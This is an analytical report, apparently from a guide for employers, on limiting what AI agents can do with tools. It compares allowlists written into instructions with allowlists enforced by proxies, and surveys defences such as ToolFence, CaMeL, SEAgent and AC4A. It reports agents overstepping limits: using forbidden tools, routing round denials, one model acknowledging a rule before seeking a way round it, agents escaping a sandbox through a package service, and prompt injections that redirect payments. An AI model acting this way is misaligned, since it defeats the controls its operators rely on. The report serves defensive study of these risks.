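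The claim that substitution cannot be prevented does not apply to agents. Lian and colleagues removed recovery hints from denials but kept them for faults, which cut the substitution rate for high-risk actions from 63% to 18%. When the software also recorded each denied result and refused any later call that would produce it, the rate fell to zero. The agents still recovered from 82% of real faults, compared with 83% without either measure. Munirathinam likewise found that ending the agent's loop in software stopped it in 120 of 120 runs, while asking it to stop worked in 23%.

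The zero follows from the design, because the software had a rule for recognising the forbidden result in each scenario. An employer would have to write its own rules. That is fairly easy for "no customer files in the vendor's folder", but much harder for "no confidential information leaves the company", which an agent could break with an email, a web search or a comment in public code.

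## Does an agent keep to a list of permitted tools?

An agent usually keeps to a list of permitted tools in its instructions, but not always. If software outside the model enforces the list, it can block unlisted tool calls that pass through it, whether or not the agent follows its instructions.

### The same list, instructed and enforced

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared the two directly. The May 2026 experiment used a registry of 507 tools in MCP format, modelled on real services such as Stripe for payments and GitHub for code. Each tool had a domain tag, such as payments, analytics or customer records, and each agent had permission to use the tools in one domain.

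Uppala then wrote 200 tasks to tempt agents out of their domain. In one, a user asks a customer-records agent to update a client's record and charge the client's card, although the payment tools are off limits. There were 50 tasks of each of four types: the user named the forbidden operation openly, implied it, claimed special authority, or asked for it after a harmless first step.

Three models did every task under three conditions. In the first, the model was given 71 to 182 tools from both domains and no guidance. In the second, it was given the same tools, but its instructions named every permitted tool and forbade all others, however the user framed the task. In the third, a proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

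| Model | No guidance | List in the instructions | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The "no guidance" column does not measure disobedience, because nobody had told those models to avoid payment tools. Using one to charge a card was a sensible choice. Uppala's abstract attributes the 48–68% rates to models "even when explicitly instructed not to", but the paper's methods and results show that these models had no such instruction. The rates for models that did were 4% to 37%.

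With the list in their instructions, Llama and Haiku made no forbidden calls when the request came after a harmless first step. Haiku made forbidden calls most often when the user claimed special authority (22%), and Qwen did so most often when the user only implied the forbidden action (58%). Uppala concludes that how well a model obeys the list is not reliably related to its general capability, but three models are too few to establish that.

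### The proxy's two checks

Each agent carries a signed token that states its role, and a policy file lists the tags each role may use. The proxy checks them twice.

1. When the agent asks which tools are available, the proxy reads its role and returns only the tools with a permitted tag.
2. When the agent calls a tool, the proxy compares the tool's tags with the role again, and forwards the call only if they match.

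The first check hides forbidden tools from the model. The second is needed because a model can call a tool it was never shown, either by inventing a name that happens to exist or by taking one from a prompt injection. The proxy adds little delay. On a single test machine, it took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to return a list of tools, while a model typically takes at least half a second to respond.

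The 0% follows from this design. Uppala counted a violation when a model selected a tool from the forbidden domain, and the third condition had no such tools to select. A model that picked tools at random would also have scored 0%. Uppala acknowledges that the result is 0% "by design". The 600 runs with the proxy therefore don't measure how well the models obey. They also can't show that the policy file or the tags are right, because the count relies on the same tags.

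Hiding a tool may also work better than refusing a call to it. In experiments by Lian and colleagues, refusals that hinted at another route often led agents to take it. An agent that never sees the forbidden tool does not get such a refusal.

### A small failure rate over many tasks

A 4% failure rate may sound acceptable, but the risk builds up over many tasks, just as it does when an agent tries many routes. If violations are independent, Llama's chance of at least one in 20 tempting tasks is

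1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56, or about 56%.

At Haiku's 11.5% violation rate, the chance of at least one violation in 20 tasks is 91%, and at Qwen's 37% a violation is practically certain. The 4% rate is uncertain because it is based on eight violations in 200 tasks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8% to 7.7%, so the chance over 20 tasks could be between 30% and 80%.

These rates apply to tasks designed to tempt the model. If only one in 100 of an agent's tasks is like that, it will take about 2,000 tasks to reach the same 56%, which a busy company could run in a day.

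Real tasks are also not independent. Uppala ran the models at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer each time it receives the same request. Repeating a request that the model handled correctly therefore adds little risk, but a request that got past the list once will probably do so again. This helps an attacker, who can vary the wording until a request gets through and then reuse it.

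### What happens when the model may decline

Two of the three models are small and date from 2024. The third, Haiku 4.5, is one of Anthropic's smaller models and dates from 2025, although Uppala describes it as a frontier system.

A bigger problem is that Uppala forced the models to call a tool in every task. If no permitted tool could charge the card, a model could keep to the list only by calling a permitted tool that didn't help. In ordinary use, an agent can decline or ask a question.

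In a follow-up experiment, Uppala let the models answer without calling a tool and gave each one 100 requests that its permitted tools could not satisfy. With the list in its instructions, Haiku made no call in 99% of cases, so it used a forbidden tool at most once. Forcing it to choose a tool may therefore explain much of its earlier 11.5%, although the new requests may also have been less likely to prompt forbidden calls. Qwen made no call in 35% of cases and Llama in only 13%. Uppala does not report how many of their calls went to forbidden tools.

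With the proxy, Qwen made no call in 86% of cases and Llama in 29%. In the other 71%, Llama tried to call a tool even though none it could see could do the job. A filtered list prevents forbidden calls, but it does not ensure that a model stops when it has no suitable tool.

### The cost for harmless work

The follow-up also included 140 harmless requests that the permitted tools could satisfy. The table shows how often each model completed them exactly.

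| Model | No guidance | List in the instructions | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% | 77.9% | 82.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.3% | 60.7% | 48.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.4% | 19.3% | 18.6% |

With filtering, Llama completed six more requests than with the instructed list and Qwen completed 17 fewer, while Haiku's result changed little. Llama may have improved because it had fewer tools to confuse, but its gain could easily be chance. Qwen's loss is harder to dismiss as chance. The proxy did not refuse any permitted call, so the loss must come from how Qwen chose among the remaining tools. Uppala does not explain this loss or why Haiku scored so low under every condition. Haiku may have asked for missing details instead of acting.

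Agents can complete fewer tasks when enforcement is stricter. Under the strictest restrictions that Davidovich and colleagues tested, completion rates fell by 7 to 18 percentage points across all 12 coding agents. Part of the drop was unavoidable because the restrictions made seven of the 89 tasks impossible. An employer should therefore test an enforced list on ordinary work with the model it plans to use.

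### Newer models

Several later studies cover newer models, but none repeats Uppala's comparison. The results depend heavily on whether the rule is written down and how hard someone tries to bypass it.

Models often overstep limits that are only implied. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models tasks with a tempting shortcut and mostly unwritten boundaries. The most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, mainly by reading data they did not need. Over four attempts at each task, no model used an unpermitted tool in more than 19% of tasks. These figures come from a stress test, so they are not estimates of how often agents overstep at work.

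Written lists work much better on harmless requests. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on requests such as checking a bank balance. Without a list, the models called between 1.2 and 2.4 times as many tools as they needed. When the prompt named only the required tools, the average ratio fell to 0.96, and the models called no fewer of the necessary tools. However, the researchers knew the right tools for every request in advance, which an employer rarely does. When they added unnecessary tools to the list, the models called more unnecessary tools, roughly in proportion to the number added. An enforced list that included the same unnecessary tools would also have allowed those calls.

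A written ban also held in Xu and Wu (2026), *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*. In July 2026 they tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 14 office tasks with a target that the agent could reach only by using a forbidden tool. Neither version used the tool in any of 840 runs. The temptation was often weak, though. Only 30 runs included a message, sent while the agent could still use the tool, that using it would count towards the target.

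Zero failures also do not prove that the true rate is zero. For one group of 84 runs, Xu and Wu give a 95% upper limit of 3.5%. This is the rate u at which 84 clean runs in a row would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − u)⁸⁴ = 0.05, which gives u ≈ 0.035.

At that rate, there would still be a 51% chance of at least one violation in 20 tasks. Pooling all 840 runs lowers the limit to about 0.4%, but this assumes the runs are independent, which they may not be because they repeat the same 14 tasks.

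OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the best result under attack. When an automated attacker, acting as the user, tried to override the developer's instructions, the model resisted 99.99% of the time. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 0.2% in 20 attempts and 63% in 10,000. OpenAI trains its models against automated attackers of this kind, so an unfamiliar attacker might do better.

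Astra did less well in other tests. After an access error or similar warning, it looked for another way to finish the task in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI notes that these were mostly low-stakes situations, and warns that a test without failures does not show that a model will respect every restriction. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) found that clarifying which targets were permitted made attacks on other targets much rarer but did not end them.

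An agent can also recognize a rule and still break it. In one of the sessions in which Kimi K3 broke a written rule against changing a file, Lim and Neo found that the model had acknowledged the rule and then looked for a way round it.

Rules about a tool's arguments seem harder for agents to follow than rules about its name. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 policies such as a $500 limit on transfers. It still made a forbidden call in 13% to 15% of the test cases designed to produce one. Without the policy, it did so in 98% to 99% of them, but this rate was bound to be high because the researchers built the cases from forbidden calls that an agent without the policy had already made. With the policy, it also refused about 9% of harmless requests. Every forbidden call used a permitted tool, so a list of tool names would not have stopped any of them.

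Shang and colleagues also trained a second model to check each call before it ran. With this guard, 8% of the cases still ended in a forbidden call. The guard works outside the agent, but it is also a language model, so it can't guarantee that every forbidden call is blocked, as a fixed check of tool names against the list can.

Attempts to bypass restrictions appear to be rare in real use. Anthropic monitored internal use of Claude Opus 5 and reports finding attempts to bypass safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single model output, and a long task can need hundreds. At 0.01% per completion, a task with 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of containing an attempt, if attempts are independent. The figure also excludes any attempts the monitoring missed.

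### When to use instructions

Most written rules can't simply be moved out of the instructions and into software, where enforcement would not depend on the model. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, collected 481 public instruction files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Only about 4% to 16% of the security rules in them had a matching built-in control, depending on how exact the match had to be. The built-in controls can enforce a ban on a particular command by comparing the command with the rule. But they can't recognise a password in a file, so enforcing a ban on saving passwords in a project's code would require a separate scanner.

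A list of permitted tools is one of the easier rules for software to enforce, since a tool is either on it or not. If the list is only in the agent's instructions, the employer has no guarantee that the agent will keep to it. Yan points out that developers may not notice this, because the instruction file doesn't show which rules software will enforce.

Instructions are useful alongside an enforced list because they can influence which permitted tool an agent chooses. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on tasks they could complete with either ordinary or unnecessarily powerful tools. They labelled each tool with its level of privilege and told the models to prefer the least powerful one that would do. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without an overly powerful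 tool rose from 19% to 51%, but Parkinson and colleagues recommend labels only as a complement to enforcement.

### What the proxy takes for granted

Uppala's guarantee covers an agent that tries to use tools outside its role. It depends on three assumptions that the proxy can't check.

- The tool registry is trustworthy. If an attacker can add a malicious tool under a permitted tag, the proxy will offer it to the agent.
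- Identities are sound. Anyone who steals the key that signs the tokens can create a token for any role.
- No agent delegates work to another agent with wider permissions. If an analytics agent asks a payments agent to issue a refund, the proxy sees a permitted call from the payments agent.

Like any proxy, it also has no effect on calls that bypass it. An agent may be able to make such calls if it has a command line or its own copy of a service's password.

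The tags need as much care as the policy file. A tool can have several tags, and the proxy shows it to any role that is allowed at least one of them. If a tool that reports on sales and issues refunds is tagged for both analytics and payments, an analytics agent will receive the refund function too. To prevent this, the employer would have to split the tool in two or add a rule on its arguments.

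## What can an agent still do with permitted tools only?

Even if software blocks every call to a tool that isn't on the allowlist, an agent can still choose a permitted tool's arguments, run other programs through a general-purpose tool, combine harmless calls into a harmful sequence, use a tool that has changed since someone approved it, and affect whatever the permitted services connect to. Researchers have proposed remedies for all five gaps, but these remedies need extra rules that someone has to write.

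### Arguments

A payment agent needs a tool such as send_money, which takes a recipient and an amount. If the allowlist contains only the tool's name, the agent can pay any amount to anyone. An attacker who plants text in something the agent reads can then redirect a payment by getting the agent to use a different account number, without needing a forbidden tool. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this within-tool hijacking.

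An employer could add a fixed list of approved payees, but the list would have to cover every payment a user might legitimately request. ToolFence instead derives a rule from each user request, such as a request that the agent pay $100 to a company called BillPay.

1. Before the agent starts, a separate language model receives the user's request and a list of tools that the employer has reviewed. It receives no emails, web pages or other outside text. It writes a permit for one use of send_money, with BillPay as the recipient and $100 as the amount.
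2. The agent works as usual and proposes tool calls.
3. Before each call runs, ordinary code compares it with the permit. The tool, the sensitive arguments, the stage of the task and the number of uses must all match.
4. Once the payment has gone through, the permit is spent, so the agent cannot pay twice.

If an email leads the agent to try to pay Mallory, the code blocks the call because the recipient doesn't match the permit. A permit can also specify a source instead of a value. When the user asks the agent to pay the recipient listed on a particular bill, the code accepts only a recipient that appears in that bill. It rejects an account number from an email, even if the agent treats that number as correct.

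The model that writes the permits cannot predict every step. For example, an agent that has to reply to an email with a certain file may first need to search a shared drive. When no permit covers a call, another language model reviews it and may approve a new permit. In a test with the model Llama 3.3 70B, Li and colleagues removed this review, and the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% it completed with no defence. When they removed the checks on arguments instead, the attackers' success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%.

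They also measured how much a tool name contributes on its own. They checked 285 unauthorised calls against progressively narrower rules.

| Rule | Further calls stopped | Calls still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name only | 31 | 254 (89%) |
| Plus the source of the arguments | 23 | 231 (81%) |
| Plus the stage of the task | 113 | 118 (41%) |
| Plus a limit on uses | 113 | 5 (2%) |

The 89% overstates the weakness of a tool list. The researchers had added calls made at the wrong stage and repeated calls to test the last two checks, and these presumably make up the two groups of 113. Without them, checking tool names alone would have stopped 31 of the remaining 59 calls, and checking argument sources as well would have stopped 54. None of the rules refused any of the 227 legitimate calls.

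The five remaining calls all came from one banking task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord. The number came from the user, so checking its source could not reveal the problem.

ToolFence's final check is ordinary code, but a language model writes the rule that the code applies. If the model writes a permit that is too broad, the code will enforce it. Li and colleagues name overly broad approvals by the reviewing model as one reason some attacks still succeed. Any system of this kind also has a problem when the user makes a second request, because the policy has to change while the agent's context already contains outside text. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it safe to clear the context and derive a new policy, but the agent then loses everything it has learned so far.

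### General-purpose tools

Rules on arguments work for send_money because the recipient and the amount describe the effect, but they work badly for an interpreter such as Python, which runs whatever code it receives. The argument is then itself a program, which can read files, open connections and start other programs. An agent that is allowed to run an interpreter can therefore do almost anything the user's account can do.

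The coding assistant's list does not include an interpreter, but most coding assistants also need to edit files. If file editing is added to the list, the assistant can write a new test containing any code and run it. It can then use "run tests" as an interpreter, although neither entry looks dangerous by itself.

Software can catch some dangerous commands by examining the code before running it. But a classic result in computer science shows that no method can correctly predict the behaviour of every program. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent in effect writes new programs for each task, so there is nothing to analyse in advance.

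One remedy is to replace the general tool with narrow ones. An agent that needs Python only to add up columns in spreadsheets could have a tool that does only that. The employer can then write sensible rules for the tool's arguments, but has to build another tool whenever the agent needs to do something new.

Another option is to let the agent write code but run it in an interpreter with almost no powers of its own. In CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, the agent writes a plan in Python, and a custom interpreter runs the plan and checks every tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, notes that CaMeL's policies constrain the agent's observable actions rather than relying only on the model to resist malicious instructions.

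This protection weakens if one of the permitted tools is an ordinary command line, because CaMeL's interpreter does not control the programs that the command line starts. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues more broadly that neither CaMeL nor FIDES, a similar system, offers a sound guarantee for the arbitrary programs that agents generate. If an agent needs an unrestricted interpreter, a sandbox around it has to set the limits.

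### Combinations

Suppose an AI office assistant is allowed to read the user's email, open web pages and send messages, which are all ordinary tasks. A prompt injection in a web page could then cause it to send private data from the mailbox to someone outside the company. Checking each call separately would not catch this, because every call is on the allowlist.

Information-flow control addresses this by tracking the data. *The LLMbda Calculus* defines this control as a system that labels data by origin and blocks it from entering sensitive destinations. A rule can then allow the assistant to send messages but forbid it to send the contents of the mailbox to a stranger.

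CaMeL combines such rules with a strict division between planning and reading. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains the design using the example of a user who wants an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague.

1. A "privileged" model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to the colleague.
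2. A "quarantined" model receives the notes and writes the summary. It cannot call any tools.
3. The interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the security policies. One policy might refuse to email anything derived from private data to a person who has no right to read that data.

An instruction hidden in the notes never reaches the privileged model, which writes the plan as a program, so outside text can't add a step. If the program already has more than one branch, the text can at most influence which one it takes.

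But outside text can still change the values that the plan uses. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asked a CaMeL agent to let a relative into the house. The agent followed the correct plan, but a tampered message led it to admit the wrong person. CaMeL's data policies exist for such cases, and one could require that a visitor's identity come from a trusted source. However, the user had told the agent to take the identity from a message, so a strict policy would have blocked the legitimate request too.

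Information-flow rules also work only if existing data has labels, according to *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduces FIDES. The benchmark used in the paper had no labels, so the researchers inferred suitable ones from the tasks. An employer would have to work out labels for its own mailboxes, shared drives and databases. A simple rule, such as treating everything from outside the company as untrusted, is easy to apply but will be wrong about many regular suppliers and customers.

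SEAgent, the system that Ji and colleagues built, avoids much of this work by labelling tools, databases and agents instead of individual pieces of data. It uses mandatory access control, in which central rules apply whatever the agent decides. Each tool has five labels:

- its target, which can be local, external or physical
- its action, which can be to read, write or execute
- how sensitive the operation is
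- whether its output is trustworthy
- whether its output contains personal data

While the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of how information flows between users, agents, tools and databases. It blocks a call if the path leading to it matches a forbidden pattern. For example, one rule blocks `send_email` if the path to it includes a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data. Another stops untrusted external content from leading to important write or execute operations.

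SEAgent doesn't track individual values, so its rules are imprecise. Once the agent has read a sensitive personal record, the email rule blocks every later email in that round of work, even an unrelated one such as a lunch invitation. SEAgent also allows any call that matches no rule, which makes it a denylist of paths. The email rule covers only one tool, so a second messaging tool would need its own rule unless a more general one applied. SEAgent therefore works better alongside a tool allowlist than in place of one.

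Data can also pass through several agents, which Uppala's proxy handled poorly. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL did not protect the whole group, because text that one agent treated as untrusted could reach another as an instruction. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, uses separate channels for instructions and data between agents, and its interpreter keeps anything from a tool's output out of the instructions. SEAgent's graph includes messages between agents, so a single rule can block a path through several of them.

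### Changes after approval

An approval covers a tool as it was when someone reviewed it. After that, the publisher of a package can release a new version, an MCP server can change a tool's description, and a remote service can start handling data differently, all without changing the name on the list.

The usual remedy is pinning, which means approving one exact version. The list stores a fingerprint of the reviewed file, known as a hash. This is a short value that software computes from the file's contents, and in practice any change to the contents produces a different value. Before using a new copy, the software checks that

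hash(file received) = hash(file reviewed).

For the coding assistant, "install package" would become a list of specific package versions and their hashes, including all dependencies. If an attacker replaced a file in the public registry, the install would then fail with an error instead of running the attacker's code on the developer's laptop.

Web browsers have a feature called Subresource Integrity, which ensures that a script from another company has not changed since the web page's developer approved it. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that current agents lack comparable protection for the instructions they pick up from tool descriptions and add-ons, partly because it is hard to establish where an instruction came from.

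ToolFence lets the agent read the current tool descriptions, including those written by third parties. But the model that writes the permits and the code that checks them use a separate, fixed record of the tools the employer has reviewed. The record lists each tool's identity, arguments and kind of effect, and which arguments are sensitive. A malicious description can therefore lead the agent to propose a call, but cannot create a permit for it. On MCPTox, a benchmark of attacks through tool descriptions, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 38.1% to 6.1% for the model Qwen3-max.

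Pinning works best for files that the employer can store. For a remote service, the employer can pin the description and the format of the arguments, but the provider can still change the code on its servers without altering either. SEAgent has a related weakness because its labels are static, so a tool that changes for the worse keeps its old labels. Ji and colleagues assume that the tools come from a trusted supplier. Pinning also takes continuing work, since a pinned version gets no security fixes until someone reviews the update.

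### Reach

A graph of permitted connections shows how far an agent's reach extends. If an arrow from x to y means that x can use y, start y or get something from it, then

reach(agent) = every item at the end of a chain of arrows that starts at the agent.

The coding assistant's graph looks roughly like this.

```
coding assistant
 ├─ read repository → project files
 ├─ run tests → test code → developer's account
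 │                            └→ saved passwords → other company services
 └─ install package
      ├→ package service → internet
      └→ set-up code → developer's account (as above)
```

Three entries on the allowlist lead to eight further items, including saved passwords and other company services that nobody put on the list. The graph also shows which connections are worth cutting. If the employer blocks package set-up code, the assistant can still reach the developer's account through the tests. If the assistant instead runs under a separate account with no saved passwords, neither route leads to the company's other services.

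An arrow shows only that a connection exists. The package service, for example, should only fetch packages from the internet, but a flaw that lets other requests through could give the assistant access to the rest of the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents in the company's internal tests reached the internet through a package service that their sandboxes allowed them to use. When reviewing a list, it is therefore safer to assume that every arrow can carry any request unless a separate control prevents it. Replacing the package service with one that holds only reviewed packages and has no internet connection would remove the arrow from the service to the internet.

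Another approach is to attach permissions to the resources that need protection instead of to tools. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes an access control framework for agents that does this. Each permission combines a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. Resources form a tree, so permission to read the calendar for all of 2026 includes June.

When the agent calls a tool, AC4A intercepts the call. A function from the application's developer converts the tool's name and arguments into the permissions that the call needs. AC4A then subtracts the permissions that the user has granted and allows the call only if nothing is left:

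needed − granted = ∅.

If an agent asks for all events in June and July but the user has granted access only to June, AC4A refuses the call because July isn't covered. Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this with an agent that planned a trip. With permission only to read June events, it could not read July events or add an event on 29 June. It could search for flights, but it needed the user's permission to book a particular flight and a further permission to read the user's credit card details.

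With AC4A, one permission governs every tool that can read the calendar, provided that the tools' calls pass through AC4A. Tool lists often lack this protection. AC4A doesn't protect the same events in a backup file that the agent can open with a program outside the framework. It also relies entirely on the developer's function to report what each call reads. If the function reports only January for a call that reads into February, AC4A will let the agent read both.

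AC4A's permissions are also less exact than ToolFence's. They last until the user removes them, so an agent allowed to change one event on a certain date can later delete a different event on that date. AC4A also cannot easily express a rule such as allowing purchases below $200. Sharma and Grossman plan to add such conditions. For now, a payment agent would be safer with a permit that covers one amount and expires after one use.

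### Agents that use a screen or browser

An agent that operates a screen has tools such as "click" and "type". If an allowlist permits these tools, the agent can do whatever the user could do in any open program, so in practice the tools are almost as general as an interpreter.

This limits most of the remedies above. Christodorescu and colleagues note that CaMeL and FIDES assume the agent's tools have clear meanings. ToolFence works only if the sensitive arguments are known, and SEAgent would have to give "click" a single set of labels, whether the agent is opening a menu or confirming a bank transfer.

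On web pages, AC4A covers the forbidden parts with a dark box before the agent receives the page. It uses a configuration file that records which parts of the page show or change which resources. In the trip example, the Microsoft Outlook calendar stayed hidden until the user gave permission to read June, and the button for saving a new event stayed hidden even after that.

These files are hard to maintain. Many websites generate random names for page elements, and a redesign can make a file obsolete. Anything the file doesn't mention remains visible, so a mistake may expose data without causing an error. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining the mappings AC4A's most significant practical limitation. They wrote the file for Outlook without Microsoft's involvement, which shows that third parties can do this work, but a website's maker may break a mapping without knowing it exists.

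Rules can instead be applied to the messages between browser and website, which avoids the problem of page design but relies on information from the website's developers. Neither method covers ordinary desktop programs, where an agent may have only the mouse and keyboard.

### What the systems stop and what they cost

Three of the four systems have benchmark results. Most of these come from AgentDojo, which simulates an office, a bank, a chat service and a travel agency, and plants malicious instructions in the material agents read. MultiAgentDojo divides the same tasks among several agents. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

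| System and test | Who writes the rules | Successful attacks, without and with the system | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence (Li and colleagues) | A language model, from the user's request and the employer's reviewed tools | 21.2%, 0% (AgentDojo) | 66.3%, 64.3% (AgentDojo) |
| CaMeL (Li and colleagues) | A language model writes the plan; whoever deploys the system sets the data policies | 21.2%, 0% (AgentDojo) | 66.3%, 43.1% (AgentDojo) |
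| CaMeL (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | As above, but with no data policies | 12.9%, 0.2% (MultiAgentDojo) | 21.6 points fewer (AssetOpsBench) |
| Multi-CaMeL (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | As above, but with no data policies | 12.9%, 0.0% (MultiAgentDojo) | 24.8 points fewer (AssetOpsBench) |
| SEAgent (Ji and colleagues) | The researchers wrote the rules; a language model proposed the labels and people checked them | 39.1%, 0% (AgentDojo) | 73.0%, 68.3% (API-Bank) |
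| AC4A (Sharma and Grossman) | Users grant permissions; developers or third parties write the mappings | Not measured | Not measured |

Models differ in how often attacks succeed against them without CaMeL, so the zeros do not show that the systems are equally strong. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-4.1 without CaMeL carried out 36.1% of the attackers' goals, while GPT-5.5 carried out none. CaMeL could not improve on that, and the researchers warn that GPT-5.5 might still fail against attacks that adapt to it. They ran 949 attacks per model, so a result of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% for attacks of the same kind.

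Harder attacks still succeed. The AgentLAB benchmark spreads malicious instructions over many records, so that the harmful step looks like a necessary part of the task. With Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the success rate of these attacks from 76.3% to 29.4%, and CaMeL reduced it to 35.2%. The 0% on AgentDojo is therefore not the rate an employer should expect from a patient attacker.

CaMeL's losses on ordinary tasks are large in both sets of tests. Its planning model has to write the program before anyone knows what the data will look like, so it can't adapt the plan to what the agent finds. It also needs an exact description of every tool's output. The losses are smaller with stronger models. On AssetOpsBench, which tests an agent that delegates work to four specialised ones, the loss averaged 21.6 percentage points across all five models but 13.4 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Switching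 from CaMeL to multi-CaMeL lowered these two models' scores by less than one further point.

CaMeL is also slow. In 200 runs with Qwen3-max, the average task took 6.3 seconds with no defence, 10.3 with ToolFence and 81.7 with CaMeL. Li and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own system, ToolFence, but the 23.2-point loss they measured for CaMeL is close to what Peters-Gill and colleagues found with other models and tasks.

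SEAgent's effect on ordinary work is harder to judge, because Ji and colleagues measured it on a different benchmark from the one they used to measure protection. A rule that blocks important actions after the agent has read untrusted material could prevent many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill that arrived as a file. On API-Bank, the average loss was small, but performance fell from 74.4% to 50.0% on tasks with two tools and rose on tasks with three or more.

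In a modified version of API-Bank, SEAgent blocked only two harmless tasks. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Labelling Wikipedia as trusted, as Ji and colleagues suggest, would prevent both errors, but it would also let an attacker's text through, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

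## Why do allowlists widen in use?

Allowlists widen because people notice a missing entry when it interrupts their work, while an overly broad entry causes no interruption. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this as an advantage, since users who are wrongly refused access complain and reveal the mistake. But users only complain to get more access, never less. With an AI agent, the employee waiting for the work can often widen the list with one click. An approved agent can then have permissions that the employer never reviewed, because employees grant them for much the same reasons that they turn to unapproved chatbots.

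### From one prompt to a standing rule

By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before running most shell commands, which are instructions to the computer's command line. The user could approve a command once or choose "Yes, don't ask again". According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the second choice is permanent for shell commands within a project, but lasts only until the end of the session for file edits.

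The saved rule can be much broader than the command that prompted it. The security company UpGuard (2026) notes that Claude Code may propose a rule that covers a command with any arguments, such as one that allows any Python script to run. OpenAI's agent Codex also proposes rules, and the company's *Rules* advises users to review them carefully before accepting them.

Broad rules prevent the most interruptions. Suppose that in one day a coding assistant runs the same test command 40 times and 60 different Python commands. If the developer saves a rule for each exact command, she gets 61 prompts, one for the tests and one for each Python command. If she allows all Python commands when the first one prompts her, she gets two. But the broad rule also gives the assistant unrestricted use of Python, the kind of general-purpose tool that a narrow list was meant to exclude.

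Narrow rules are also hard to write. Anthropic's documentation describes rules that try to restrict a command's arguments as "fragile", because people and agents can write the same request in several ways. A rule may fail to match a harmless variant, which triggers another approval prompt and gives the user more reason to choose a broader rule. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health described maintaining lists of approved commands by hand as tedious, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's published collection of customer accounts.

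Nothing comparable prompts anyone to remove a rule. A developer who allowed Python for one afternoon's work gets no reminder a month later that the agent can still run it.

### What developers' lists permit

In August 2026, Anthropic published figures on Claude Code to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic also reported that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which it considers nearly equivalent.

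Its wording leaves unclear what the 5% and the 43% are shares of. If they are shares of all active users, 48% of users have a very broad rule, which is nearly everyone who has made a rule at all. If they are shares of the users with rules, the figure is

0.48 × 0.495 ≈ 0.24, or about 24% of active users.

Even on the lower reading, roughly a quarter of users had an allowlist that barely restricted the agent. Anthropic also reports growth of about five percentage points every five weeks, but does not make clear which share grew.

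UpGuard's count gives some independent support. It collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public projects on GitHub and found that 14.5% allowed any Python script, 14.4% allowed any Node.js script, and 2.6% let the agent start a command shell directly. It also found that 22.2% allowed the standard command for deleting files, though this group overlaps with the earlier ones. Only 1.1% contained any rule that denied something. These figures are for projects rather than people, so they cannot settle which reading of Anthropic's numbers is right. Developers normally keep such files private, and those who publish them may be less careful than most.

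An allowlist has no effect if the user turns off all the prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them. Some of these sessions may have been reasonably safe, since the documentation recommends this mode only for isolated environments, but Anthropic does not report how many ran in one.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. The most frequently cited figure is that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic had earlier reported 93%.

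A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, because most prompts are probably harmless. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9% of them. The 97% approval rate is consistent with either a careful user who also refuses some unhelpful commands or someone who clicks "yes" without reading and occasionally stops.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

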